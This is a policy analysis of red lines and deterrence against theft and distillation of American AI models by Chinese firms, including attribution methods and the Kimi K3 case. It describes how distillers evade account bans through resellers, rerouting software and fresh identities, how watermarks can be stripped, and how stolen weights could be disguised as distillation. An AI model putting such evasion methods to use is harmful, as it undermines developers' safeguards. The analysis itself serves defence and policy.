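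The means of getting access also depend on the seller. Anthropic refuses to serve the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a subsidiary that could openly become Google's customer would have to lie to become Anthropic's. A red line based on deception would therefore depend partly on which customers each company chooses to serve. Washington could reduce this problem by setting one rule for all the sellers.

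Arguably, the subsidiary did deceive the seller by accepting terms it never meant to keep. Counting that as deception would close a large gap, but it would bring back the problem with the House bill, under which any breach of a developer's terms could be enough. A threshold based on lies about the customer's identity would be clearer than one based on lies about its intentions.

**Purchased logs.** A company can also train on American models' answers by buying logs of other people's conversations. Suppose a German firm builds a customer-service program on Claude, stores the conversations and sells them to a Chinese laboratory. The laboratory doesn't need to open an account or evade a block. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign developers have bought logs of conversations held through legitimate accounts,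 which is much harder to stop than direct distillation. The buyer can't choose the questions, so it probably learns less from each answer.

A government could forbid companies to buy logs that they know came from fraudulent accounts, much as the law forbids handling stolen goods. That rule wouldn't cover the German firm's logs. Its customers might have a better complaint than Anthropic, since nobody asked them whether a foreign laboratory could read their conversations. Privacy is also at stake in Anthropic's allegation, reported by WDEZ, that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed live customer conversations, some containing sensitive information, through Claude.

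*Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported a software flaw at OpenAI that could have made it cheaper to distil a rival model from hidden reasoning. Both what is taken and how it is taken count against a company that exploits such a flaw, because the developer never offered the reasoning traces to anyone. A court might still decide that this did not make them a trade secret.

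A company that distils an open-weight model uses something the model's developer chose to publish. It may have to follow a licence, but it doesn't need fake accounts to get access. Distilling an American open-weight model also does little to help a company catch up with the leading American models if its own country already has better open-weight models. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* reported that the strongest American open-weight model trailed the best Chinese ones.

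### Whether the line would condemn American companies

A red line is easier to defend if the government drawing it would accept the same rule for its own companies. A line against all unauthorised distillation fails this test because, by Musk's testimony, xAI would have crossed it. According to LatestLY's *Elon Musk Admits xAI Used OpenAI Models for Grok Training*, he told the court that it was standard to use other AIs to "validate" one's own. His admission was about distillation, which goes further than validation because it involves training on another model's answers.

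xAI is on both sides of this dispute. MeriTalk reports that the American agencies' September advisory listed Grok, xAI's model, among those that Chinese companies had targeted.

Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. The first stage of Inkling's fine-tuning used synthetic data from other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Raschka's *Inkling architecture benchmark notes*. Most of the computing power used after pretraining then went into reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab's announcement, *Inkling* (2026), describes the model as trained from scratch. Both accounts can be true, because a developer can start with random weights and later train on another model's answers. The company plans to use only its own fine-tuning data for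 its next model, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*.

This is a weaker example of hypocrisy than it looks. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines had no need to deceive anyone or steal anything. Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot doesn't establish that Kimi K2.5 learned from Claude, but if the model did, some of that learning may have reached Inkling. An American start-up could then violate a red line against benefiting from distillation by using a free download.

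Some American companies can claim to have relied less on other models' outputs. Microsoft AI (2026) says that it used no text generated by language models to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1, and that it tried to remove such text from the data it collected. However, this statement covers only pretraining, and developers mostly train on a teacher model's answers after that stage.

PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, criticising terms that forbid distillation. He said model developers needed fair use rights to train on public data, but found it "ironic" that they then restricted distillation and reserved the right to learn from their customers' usage. He argued that if learning flows in only one direction, model owners gain at the expense of the people whose knowledge they use. Microsoft builds its own models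 and could benefit from looser terms, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

AI companies can reply that a public web page is different from a service whose customers agree to its terms. That argument is weaker where a website's terms also forbade copying, or where a company trained on pirated books. If the US government called every breach of terms theft, it would invite questions about how American companies collected their own training data.

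China's Commerce Ministry said on 9 September that distillation was a neutral technique used around the world, including by American companies, and that calling it an attack showed a "clear double standard", according to Chen and Li. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models. The American agencies partly agree, since their advisory recognises distillation as a legitimate and useful research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

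The American reply is that the difference is fraud and evasion. Thinking Machines could download Kimi, whereas the Chinese companies allegedly invented customers and hid where their requests came from. This is a good answer on Kimi but a less complete one on xAI, because Musk's reported testimony doesn't establish how xAI got OpenAI's outputs. A line based on deception would clear xAI if it used accounts in its own name, along with any Chinese company that did the same, but Washington would have to condemn xAI too if it used false identities.

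China can object that Anthropic sells access to American companies under their own names but refuses to sell it to Chinese ones. Anthropic may fairly complain about customers who use false names to get around its ban, but China can still question the ban. A rule against false names would weigh more heavily on Chinese companies because American companies have decided not to serve them. It would still be fairer than a rule against distillation itself, because both sides could follow it. Chinese companies could go on distilling open-weight models and buying from sellers that accept them.

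### Where a rival turns next

The tests can be combined into a single line around everything, a line around weights only, or graded lines with different penalties. In a graded version, the most serious offence would be stealing weights or important unpublished methods, whoever did it and however small the files. A lesser offence would be using false identities to collect a model's answers on a large scale, or defeating a technical barrier to get its hidden reasoning. State involvement and any measurable effect on the capability gap would influence how severe the response was, but the government wouldn't have to prove either to say that someone had crossed a line.

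| Line | What it leaves unprotected | Where a rival is likely to turn | American companies it would condemn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around everything | In practice, whatever the government fails to punish | The most valuable theft, if all penalties are alike | xAI, and perhaps Thinking Machines |
| Around weights only | Methods, hidden reasoning and all other outputs | Training code, engineers and distillation | None on the conduct described here |
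| Graded | Purchases in the buyer's own name, honestly obtained logs and open-weight models | Subsidiaries, log sellers and open-weight models | Any that used deception on a large scale |

A rival that gives up one kind of taking may switch to another. Suppose a rival expects to gain 80 from stealing weights, 60 from stealing methods and 40 from distillation through false accounts, and has the staff to try only one. The next table subtracts the expected penalty from each gain. It assumes that the rival expects a penalty of 75 for taking weights when the threat covers only weights, but 30 for any act when the threat covers all three, because it has seen many small violations go unpunished. The graded penalties are 75 for weights, 50 for methods and 20 for distillation.

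| Line | Weights | Methods | Distillation | Rival's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 60 | 40 | Weights |
| Around everything | 50 | 30 | 10 | Weights |
| Around weights only | 5 | 60 | 40 | Methods |
| Graded | 5 | 10 | 20 | Distillation |

The line around weights deters the rival from stealing them, but it steals methods instead, so its gain falls only from 80 to 60. If better security put the methods out of reach, the rival would move to distillation and gain 40. Under graded penalties, it still distills because its other options are worse, but it gains only 20.

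The spacing of the penalties matters as much as their size. A rival will prefer distillation to stealing weights only if

penalty for weights − penalty for distillation > gain from weights − gain from distillation

With these gains, the expected penalty for stealing weights must exceed the expected penalty for distillation by more than 40. A government angry about distillation would break this condition if it raised the penalty for distillation from 20 to 60 but left the penalty for stealing weights at 75. The rival would then lose 20 by distilling and gain 5 by stealing weights, so stealing weights would again be more attractive. It would gain even more, 10, by stealing methods.

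These results assume that the rival picks only one act. A large state can have spies looking for weights while its companies distil, and deterring the spies doesn't necessarily lead the companies to distil more. If the gains added up, a line around weights would cut the total from 180 to 105, a drop equal to its full 75-point penalty. The actual effect is probably between these two cases, since a country that already has a stolen model gets less from distilling it.

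Rivals seem to look for substitutes. Zhipu's alleged switch from Fable to less protected models is one example. The Atlantic Council describes another from the spyware trade. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to their export controls, but some countries never joined and others enforced the rules loosely. Spyware companies set up subsidiaries abroad. After export controls restricted the Israeli company QuaDream, it used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers.

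Both examples involve a change of supplier or country, not a switch from hacking to distillation. They are stronger evidence for rivals using Singapore subsidiaries and resellers than for a spy service giving up on stealing weights and buying a model's answers instead. But distillation is an obvious option for a state that wants a capable model, has lost hope of stealing one and can still buy a good model's answers.

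The Atlantic Council would respond by regulating the whole market. It wants sellers of AI access to find out who ultimately owns their customers, including those who buy through chains of resellers, and wants the government to track individuals who reappear at new companies. These measures would make it harder to hide behind a subsidiary, but they would also impose checks on many honest businesses, some of them in allied countries whose governments would have to agree.

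A line around weights alone would be the easiest to defend, and would be reasonable for a government that feared misuse of a complete model much more than commercial competition. A government that also wants to protect its companies' lead would do better with graded lines, provided it accepts some distillation in order to keep the heavier threat credible. It would still need to decide how specific to be when announcing them.

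## Proving which act took place

Graded penalties only work if the government can tell which act took place. A rival that releases a surprisingly good model may have stolen weights, stolen training methods, distilled an American model or done good research itself, and the results can look similar from outside.

| Act | Best evidence | Who holds it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
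| Copying weights | Network logs, or a match between two weight files | The victim, and anyone who gets hold of the suspect file | An authorised transfer, or a shared open-weight ancestor |
| Stealing methods | Copied documents, messages and witnesses | The victim, former staff and the new employer | Independent discovery, or a published paper |
| Distillation | Account records, and traces in the student model | The teacher's developer, and anyone who can question the student | Ordinary heavy use, or AI-written text from the web |

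The rival's own training records would settle most cases, but American investigators have little hope of getting them from a company in China.

### Matching a copied model

A developer's network logs can show which account opened the weight file, how much data left the network and where it went. Engineers also move weights for legitimate reasons, such as backing them up or loading a new model onto a cloud company's servers, so investigators have to match each large transfer to someone who ordered it. Intruders often delete logs and encrypt what they take. Any remaining logs may show that a terabyte left the network but not what it contained.

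If the copy turns up in public, the developer can examine the file. After the Mistral leak, chief executive Arthur Mensch said that an employee of an early customer had leaked the file and that it carried a watermark, a hidden identifying mark. A developer that gives each recipient a slightly different file can work out whose copy leaked.

Even an unmarked file keeps traces of its origin. Training starts from random numbers, so two models that start separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they learn from the same text. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to hide a shared origin. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Liang and colleagues at Stanford University used this to compare 21 open-weight models, and correctly identified every pair, out of 210, that had a common ancestor. Their main test also gives the probability that two independently trained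 models would look so similar by chance, and that probability is valid whatever text the models learned from.

This makes the test unusually good at distinguishing weight theft from distillation. A stolen copy's weights would match Claude's, while a rival's own model would have unrelated weights even if it was trained on Claude's answers.

However, the test needs both files. If the thief only sells access to the stolen model, investigators have to work from its answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Liang and colleagues, 2025) relies on models remembering text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. Developers shuffle the training text randomly, so only a copy should remember text in a pattern that matches the original's training order. Across more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, the probability of a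 chance match was about one in 100 million or less in all but six cases. But the method requires the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to given texts, and many APIs don't reveal them.

Comparing ordinary answers is easier but less reliable. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena examined more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the models they flagged were derived from the suspected parent, and they found 80 to 90 per cent of all the derived models. A method that is wrong in one accusation out of every 10 to 20 may be tolerable in a licensing dispute but is an uncomfortable basis for sanctions. The share of false accusations would also be higher if fewer of the models tested were derived from the suspected parent.

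In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and concluded that Huawei had built on Alibaba's model. Huawei denied it. The correlation means little until someone has measured how often unrelated models score as high.

### Files, witnesses and shared mistakes

Stolen training methods leave no equivalent of a matching weight file. In Linwei Ding's case, prosecutors had the copied documents and the dates of his uploads and downloads. If an engineer memorizes a training recipe and copies nothing, investigators need testimony from a colleague who heard her describe it or a message in which her new employer asked for it.

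Without documents or witnesses, the victim can only point to a resemblance. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot released the reasoning models R1 and Kimi k1.5, and their technical papers described similar ways of using reinforcement learning. Each company could have developed its method without stealing from the other, because OpenAI had shown four months earlier that a model could be trained to reason at length, and many laboratories were trying to reproduce the result.

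A shared mistake is better evidence of copying than a shared good idea. Mapmakers used to draw fake streets, because a competitor whose map included one had probably copied it. In training code, the equivalent might be a misspelled variable name or an arbitrary setting that serves no purpose. Finding one requires access to the rival's code, which a model's customers never see.

An accused company could defend itself with dated records of its own experiments, including those that failed. Engineers who discover a technique usually have more failed attempts on record than engineers who copy one. But a Chinese company would be very unlikely to show its unpublished research to the American government to clear its name. An American court can appoint a neutral expert to read both sides' secrets under a confidentiality order. Governments have no such arrangement with each other, so a company's refusal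 to share its records is weak evidence of guilt.

### Customer records and reused answers

The best evidence of distillation is usually in the customer records of the company whose model was distilled. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that OpenAI said in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was among the companies OpenAI investigated. Payment details, network addresses and the prompts themselves can tie an account to a company.

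Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* summarises the signs to look for that the NSA, CISA and the FBI described in their September advisory. They include use around the clock without idle periods, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Each has an innocent explanation. A hotel chain's booking assistant runs all night, and a team of programmers that has just bought 50 subscriptions may use all of them heavily in the first week.

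Resellers make it harder to tell who is sending traffic. While investigating biological misuse, Anthropic found that what looked like one account was a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. If a laboratory distils through such a relay, a developer that attributes all the relay's traffic to the laboratory will overcount. In another of Anthropic's cases, the operator returned within days of a ban and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks, so the records of an operator's activity also break off at each ban.

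Account records show what a customer collected but not whether the customer trained a model on it, so investigators also examine the student model.

Models have recognisable writing styles. Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier for *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) that identified which of five models had written a text 97.1 per cent of the time. This result doesn't show that a model's teacher can be identified as accurately. *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), by researchers at the company Copyleaks, describes a similar detector with a false-positive rate of 0.04 per cent on texts from four families of models. The detector attributed 74.2 per cent of the texts by DeepSeek's R1 to OpenAI.

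That result made headlines, but R1 belonged to none of the four families, so the error rate doesn't apply to it. The same detector attributed almost none of the texts by Microsoft's phi-4 to any of the families, although Microsoft's researchers had described GPT-4 as phi-4's teacher. Because it missed an acknowledged case of distillation, the detector gives a government little evidence about cases where the developer denies it.

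A developer may have a list of questions that a suspect asked its model and want to know whether the suspect trained on the answers. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) proposed a test based on how confidently the student model writes its reply to each question. On one dataset, the test flagged 47 per cent of the questions used in training when set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of the unused ones. At these rates, the result for one question proves little, but results for a thousand could prove a lot, provided the student wasn't trained on the same questions from another source.

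**Watermarks.** A developer can make its model slightly favour certain words, chosen with a secret key. A "student" trained on the model's answers picks up a fainter preference for the same words. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could detect this preference in an open-weight student when only 5 per cent of its training text was watermarked, with a less than 1 in 100,000 probability that chance alone would produce such a result. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found ways to prevent or remove the inherited preference, such as rewording the answers before training or cancelling the preference afterwards.

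Even a perfect watermark would prove only that the student had learned from the teacher's text, which might have come from a web page or a purchased log. If the developer used a separate watermark key for accounts it suspects, the mark would tie the student to those accounts. The agencies already recommend quietly altering the answers sent to confirmed distillers, though mainly to spoil the training data.

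**Misnaming.** Some models identify themselves as another company's product, as users found when DeepSeek V3 called itself ChatGPT soon after its release. The web is full of ChatGPT conversations, so a model can learn the name even if its developer never used OpenAI's API. AI Productivity's *Kimi Identifies Itself as Claude When Asked What It Is* raises the possibility that Kimi's developer is instead passing its customers' questions to another company's model. Misnaming mostly exposes careless distillers, because a distiller can replace "Claude" with its own product's name before training.

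### Adding up weak signs

Investigators can combine such signs with Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the sign if the company distilled ÷ probability of the sign if it did not)

As an illustration, suppose an official starts with a 30 per cent chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that a company distilled Claude. The company's model then calls itself Claude, which the official judges twice as likely if the company distilled Claude as if it did not. The odds rise to 6 to 7, or 46 per cent, so distillation is still slightly less likely than not. Anthropic then produces account records that are ten times as likely if the company distilled Claude, and the odds rise to 60 to 7, or 90 per cent.

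An official who began at 5 per cent would reach only 51 per cent on the same evidence. This is one reason Washington and a sceptical ally can disagree in good faith about the same file.

The multiplication also assumes that the signs are independent. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted distillation by seven Chinese laboratories, and the agencies named six companies that same month. Both lists may rest partly on the same records, because Anthropic says it shares what it finds with the authorities. Counting those records twice would raise the official's estimate from 90 to 99 per cent without any new evidence.

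### From a company to its government

Proving that a company distilled a model doesn't prove that its government was responsible, and account records rarely help establish the government's role. Evidence of that role is more likely to come from an intercepted message, a payment or an official who talks, and the accusing government may not want to reveal it.

The NSA, CISA and FBI say in their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence standards define "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. If the advisory follows those standards, and if the agencies are 90 per cent sure that a company distilled, the probability that it did so and Beijing knew is between 50 and 72 per cent.

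Awareness is also a very easy standard to meet. Anthropic publicly accused three of the companies in February 2026, so from then on any Chinese official who read the news was aware of the allegation. Awareness would not be enough under either the 2015 promise or the international rules on state responsibility. It can justify asking Beijing to act, and if Beijing refused, the case that it tolerates the practice would be stronger.

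### Dates in the September advisory

The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They describe grey-market services called "transfer stations" that hide where requests come from, premium subscriptions that teams of developers share, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. These details fit what Anthropic has reported.

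The dates are less convincing. The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 models came out afterwards.

DeepSeek did release updated versions under the same names, which explains part of the list.

| American model on the list | Released | First DeepSeek version it could plausibly have helped to train |
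|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3 update of 24 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update of 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | 5 and 7 August 2025 | V3.1 at the very earliest, more likely V3.2-Exp, 29 September 2025 |
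| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which aren't the exact names of any OpenAI products. The names may refer to GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025.

The agencies' time window doesn't fit the models they list, even if later DeepSeek versions are included. Nobody outside the developers could have distilled Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025, because none was on sale. R1's last separate update also came before all three, and before Grok 4. Most likely, the agencies merged records from a longer period and filed them under DeepSeek's two best-known names. That would be careless drafting, not evidence that DeepSeek is innocent. It still matters, because distillation became a political issue through the claim that the original R1 owed its success to American models, and only GPT-4,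 GPT-4o and perhaps a "Mini" on the agencies' list existed in time to have been used for it.

Similar errors appear elsewhere. MiniMax supposedly used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but M2 came out on 27 October 2025, three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro, so the agencies presumably mean the M2.1 update in December. One Google image model appears twice in Moonshot's list, once under its nickname, Nano Banana. The list also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could have distilled without using false accounts.

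In a paper on R1 that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek said that the training data for V3's base model, on which it built R1, came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it had not deliberately added OpenAI's outputs. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

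To support this, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-7B, a small model that Alibaba released in June 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning model came out. Qwen2-7B became much better at mathematics. The result shows that a model can learn to reason without a reasoning model as its teacher, but it does not rule out that DeepSeek used one. Peer reviewers read the paper and supplementary material but did not audit DeepSeek's training data.

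DeepSeek's account and the agencies' could both be mostly true. R1 might have learned to reason largely by reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek collected outputs from American models for other skills or later versions. The skills listed in the advisory include legal work, creative writing and answering questions. These are hard to score automatically, and a teacher model's answers would help more with them.

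### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to develop its new model, Kimi K3. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that he cited information held by the American authorities. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of reaching American models, to avoid detection.

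Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him alongside outside experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless".

Xian's window is probably too short. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card, its safety documentation, on 9 June, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted Anthropic's account of the model's safeguards on 10 June. K3's launch date is barely in dispute. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) covered the launch on 16 July, the date The Insider also gives, and the one-day difference may be due to time zones. Documentation can appear before everyone has access, so 1 July may refer to a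 wider release of Fable 5. If it doesn't, Moonshot had about five weeks.

Nobody could collect the data for a model of K3's size and train it from nothing in five weeks, but a company could pretrain the model beforehand and add Fable's answers at the end. Training takes roughly 6 operations per active weight per token. If K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, according to a reader's comment on an essay about the model, fine-tuning it on 20 billion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²² operations. A thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would finish in under nine hours. Collecting and checking the answers would take much longer, but five weeks is enough for all of this, and two might be.

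So the dates neither refute nor support the accusation. Anthropic accused Moonshot of distilling Claude during those months, but it said that only one distillation case in its September report involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. If that case is Zhipu's failed attempt on Fable, nothing in the report supports the claim about Moonshot and Fable. But the report covers selected cases, and the government may have other sources. The agencies repeated in their advisory that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data for K3.

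K3's behaviour adds some evidence about Claude but very little about Fable. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that when K3 was asked what it was on 17 July, with no other instructions, it called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 17 to 69 per cent. By 20 July, K3 made no such claim in 40 runs, which suggests that Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

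The same work describes a larger set of tests by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research. The Qwen and GPT models he used for comparison never claimed to be Claude in 48 attempts each. K3 did, though mostly in response to one phrasing of the question. When he supplied the start of its reply, K3 also produced the technical name of a version of Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Real Claude models don't use such names for themselves. K3 could have learned the name from logs of Claude at work or from programmers' code on the web, but either way it refers to Opus, not Fable.

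K3's style is less like Claude's than its calling itself Claude would suggest. In tests designed to elicit lies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced 88 per cent of its honest answers with phrases such as "I want to be direct with you", compared with 11 per cent for K3 and none for GPT-5.2. Greenblatt found that K3's hidden reasoning was closer in style to that of OpenAI's models. The researchers concluded that the misnaming did not prove distillation.

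K3's abilities are mixed evidence that it was distilled from Fable. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, mentions reports that K3 was strangely weak at hacking. Distillation could explain this, because Fable refuses many hacking tasks and a model trained on its answers would have seen few examples of them. But another test put K3 about level with GPT-5.5 on security work, and K3 did very well on a computational biology test, though Fable refused to answer most of the questions.

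Mowshowitz concludes that distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, is part of the explanation for K3 but far from all of it. An early, unofficial estimate put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, which suggests that no new source caused a sudden jump. Anthropic's account records make it likely that Moonshot distilled some version of Claude. The claim that it used Fable depends mainly on evidence the government hasn't published, and how much Fable contributed to K3 is unknown.

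Moonshot promised to publish K3's weights on 27 July. Publication would let Anthropic check whether K3 contains a copy of Claude, though nobody has alleged that it does. It would also make watermark tests easier, if Anthropic had watermarked Claude's answers.

### When suspects give each other cover

Uncertainty about the culprit changes how rivals behave. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky modelled a defender facing several possible attackers. Each attacker knows what it would gain and attacks if that outweighs the retaliation it expects. The defender sees an imperfect signal of who attacked and wants to punish only the guilty. In simplified form, it retaliates against a suspect when

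p × value of punishing the guilty > (1 − p) × cost of punishing the innocent

where p is the probability that this suspect did it. If the value is 3 and the cost is 2, the defender retaliates whenever p is above 40 per cent.

Suppose the evidence fits two countries equally well. If they attack equally often, each has a 50 per cent chance of being the culprit, and both have reason to fear retaliation. If one begins to attack three times as often as the other, the chance that it is the culprit rises to 75 per cent. The chance for the other country falls to 25 per cent, which encourages it to attack because it no longer fears retaliation.

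Better detection can make a defender less likely to punish an attacker. Suppose 8 of every 10 attacks with a certain trace come from one country, which the defender therefore punishes. Investigators then detect 20 more attacks with the same trace, from many different groups. The country now accounts for only 8 of 30, or 27 per cent, so the defender stops punishing it. Insisting too much on certainty can also reduce retaliation. Suppose a signal points to one suspect with 65 per cent confidence, and the defender retaliates every time. Further investigation might split those cases into halves with 95 and 35 per cent confidence, and the defender would then retaliate in only half of them.

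Some improvements, such as reducing false alarms, strengthen deterrence in the model. Committing to a response in advance also helps, although the defender should not always promise to retaliate more after every kind of signal.

The model is about several attackers, but much of its logic also applies to one attacker with several possible acts. A state that steals Claude's weights can secretly train a student model on the stolen copy's answers and release only the student. The student's answers might resemble Claude's, but its weights would not match. The more Chinese companies distil Claude through ordinary accounts, the more readily investigators will attribute such a student to distillation. Missing account records might be a sign of theft, but purchased logs and resellers would explain their absence equally well.

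That is a serious problem for graded penalties. In the previous section's invented example, stealing weights gained a rival 80 but carried an expected penalty of 75, so the rival preferred distillation, which left it with 20. If it can pass off the theft as distillation, it expects a penalty of only 20 and keeps 60. The heavier penalty for theft then deters nobody, unless the developer's own logs show that the file left.

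## Attaching a response and announcing it

A government that can rarely be certain which act took place should threaten only what it would be willing to do on incomplete evidence. It also has to decide how much of the threat to make public.

### From a closed account to an air strike

The United States and its AI companies can respond in at least seven ways, which the table lists in rough order of severity. The last column is a judgement about which acts each response could reasonably answer.

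| Response | Who carries it out | What the rival loses | Acts it could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | The AI company | Access, until it opens new accounts | Any distillation that breaks the company's terms |
| Public naming | The company or the government | Reputation, and perhaps foreign customers | Large-scale distillation under false identities |
| Prosecution | The Justice Department | An individual's liberty, or at least the freedom to travel | Hacking, and employees copying confidential files |
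| Entity List | The Commerce Department | American chips and other exports | Knowing use of stolen methods, and the worst distillation campaigns |
| Financial sanctions | The Treasury and the State Department | American assets and most dollar payments | Theft of weights or important methods |
| Cyber disruption | Intelligence agencies or the military | Time, data and perhaps chips | Theft of a model that could do serious damage |
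| Force | The military | Data centres and lives | None of the three acts alone |

Severe responses need better evidence because they are harder to reverse. A company can ban an account on suspicion and restore it the next day if the suspicion was wrong. Lifting a sanction takes much longer, and the target may have lost its customers by then. Records that tie a thousand accounts to a reseller justify closing the accounts, but not freezing the assets of a laboratory that may not have been the reseller's customer.

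The threatened penalty must also take away something the rival still has. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to all of China, so being put on the Entity List would hurt a Chinese laboratory less than a French one. Financial sanctions could take away more, especially from a company with customers abroad, but they can hurt Americans too. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, and American investors would lose money if the Treasury cut the company off from dollars. A threat against a small start-up is more believable, although the start-up's distillation may matter less.

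An engineer who wants to go on living in California has far more to fear from prosecution than a military hacker in Beijing does.

Cyber disruption might delete a stolen weight file, but the thief can keep a second copy on an offline disk. Force is out of proportion to all three acts, because none of them kills anyone. A government might consider force if a stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would then be acting against the weapon rather than the theft.

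Proportion can mean two things here. Diplomats and lawyers usually compare a response with the harm that prompted it. Deterrence requires a comparison with the rival's gain, and because the rival may escape punishment, the penalty has to be larger than the gain:

smallest penalty that deters = gain ÷ (chance of detection × chance of response)

If a rival expects punishment in four cases out of ten, the penalty must be at least two and a half times the gain to deter it. If it expects punishment in one case out of ten, the penalty must be at least ten times the gain, and allies will probably call that excessive. Deterring the acts a government seldom punishes therefore requires the most disproportionate penalties, which the government is also least likely to impose.

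### Theft as a rival's countermove

The best-known proposal for AI deterrence, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), is about a different danger. It covers how states could deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

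"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that no great power would wait while a rival gained a decisive advantage through AI or risked losing control of its AI system. The threatened power would sabotage the rival's project first. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Its example of an escalation ladder has five levels.

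| Level | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Below the covert sabotage threshold | Spy on developers' workplace messages, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steal model weights, secretly degrade training runs or make chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, or delete code |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or their power plants |
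| Broader hostilities | Attack many data centres, or threaten assets unrelated to AI |

Weight theft on this ladder is a rival's response to a dangerous AI project, not an offence that brings retaliation. China might steal an American model's weights because it thought the US was close to dominance, or the US might do the same to China. The main example of such a project is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement.

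The paper doesn't discuss distillation, and the red line it proposes around weights is against publishing them. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree not to release the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.

The ladder still ranks two of the three acts. It places copying weights one level above reading engineers' messages, even though copying does not damage the original file. Training methods often leak through those messages, and Hendrycks and colleagues think an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies' projects. A spy who found a training recipe this way would stay on the lowest level of the ladder, but under the graded red line described earlier, he would have committed one of the gravest offences. A government that punished him heavily would be punishing something its own intelligence agencies presumably do.

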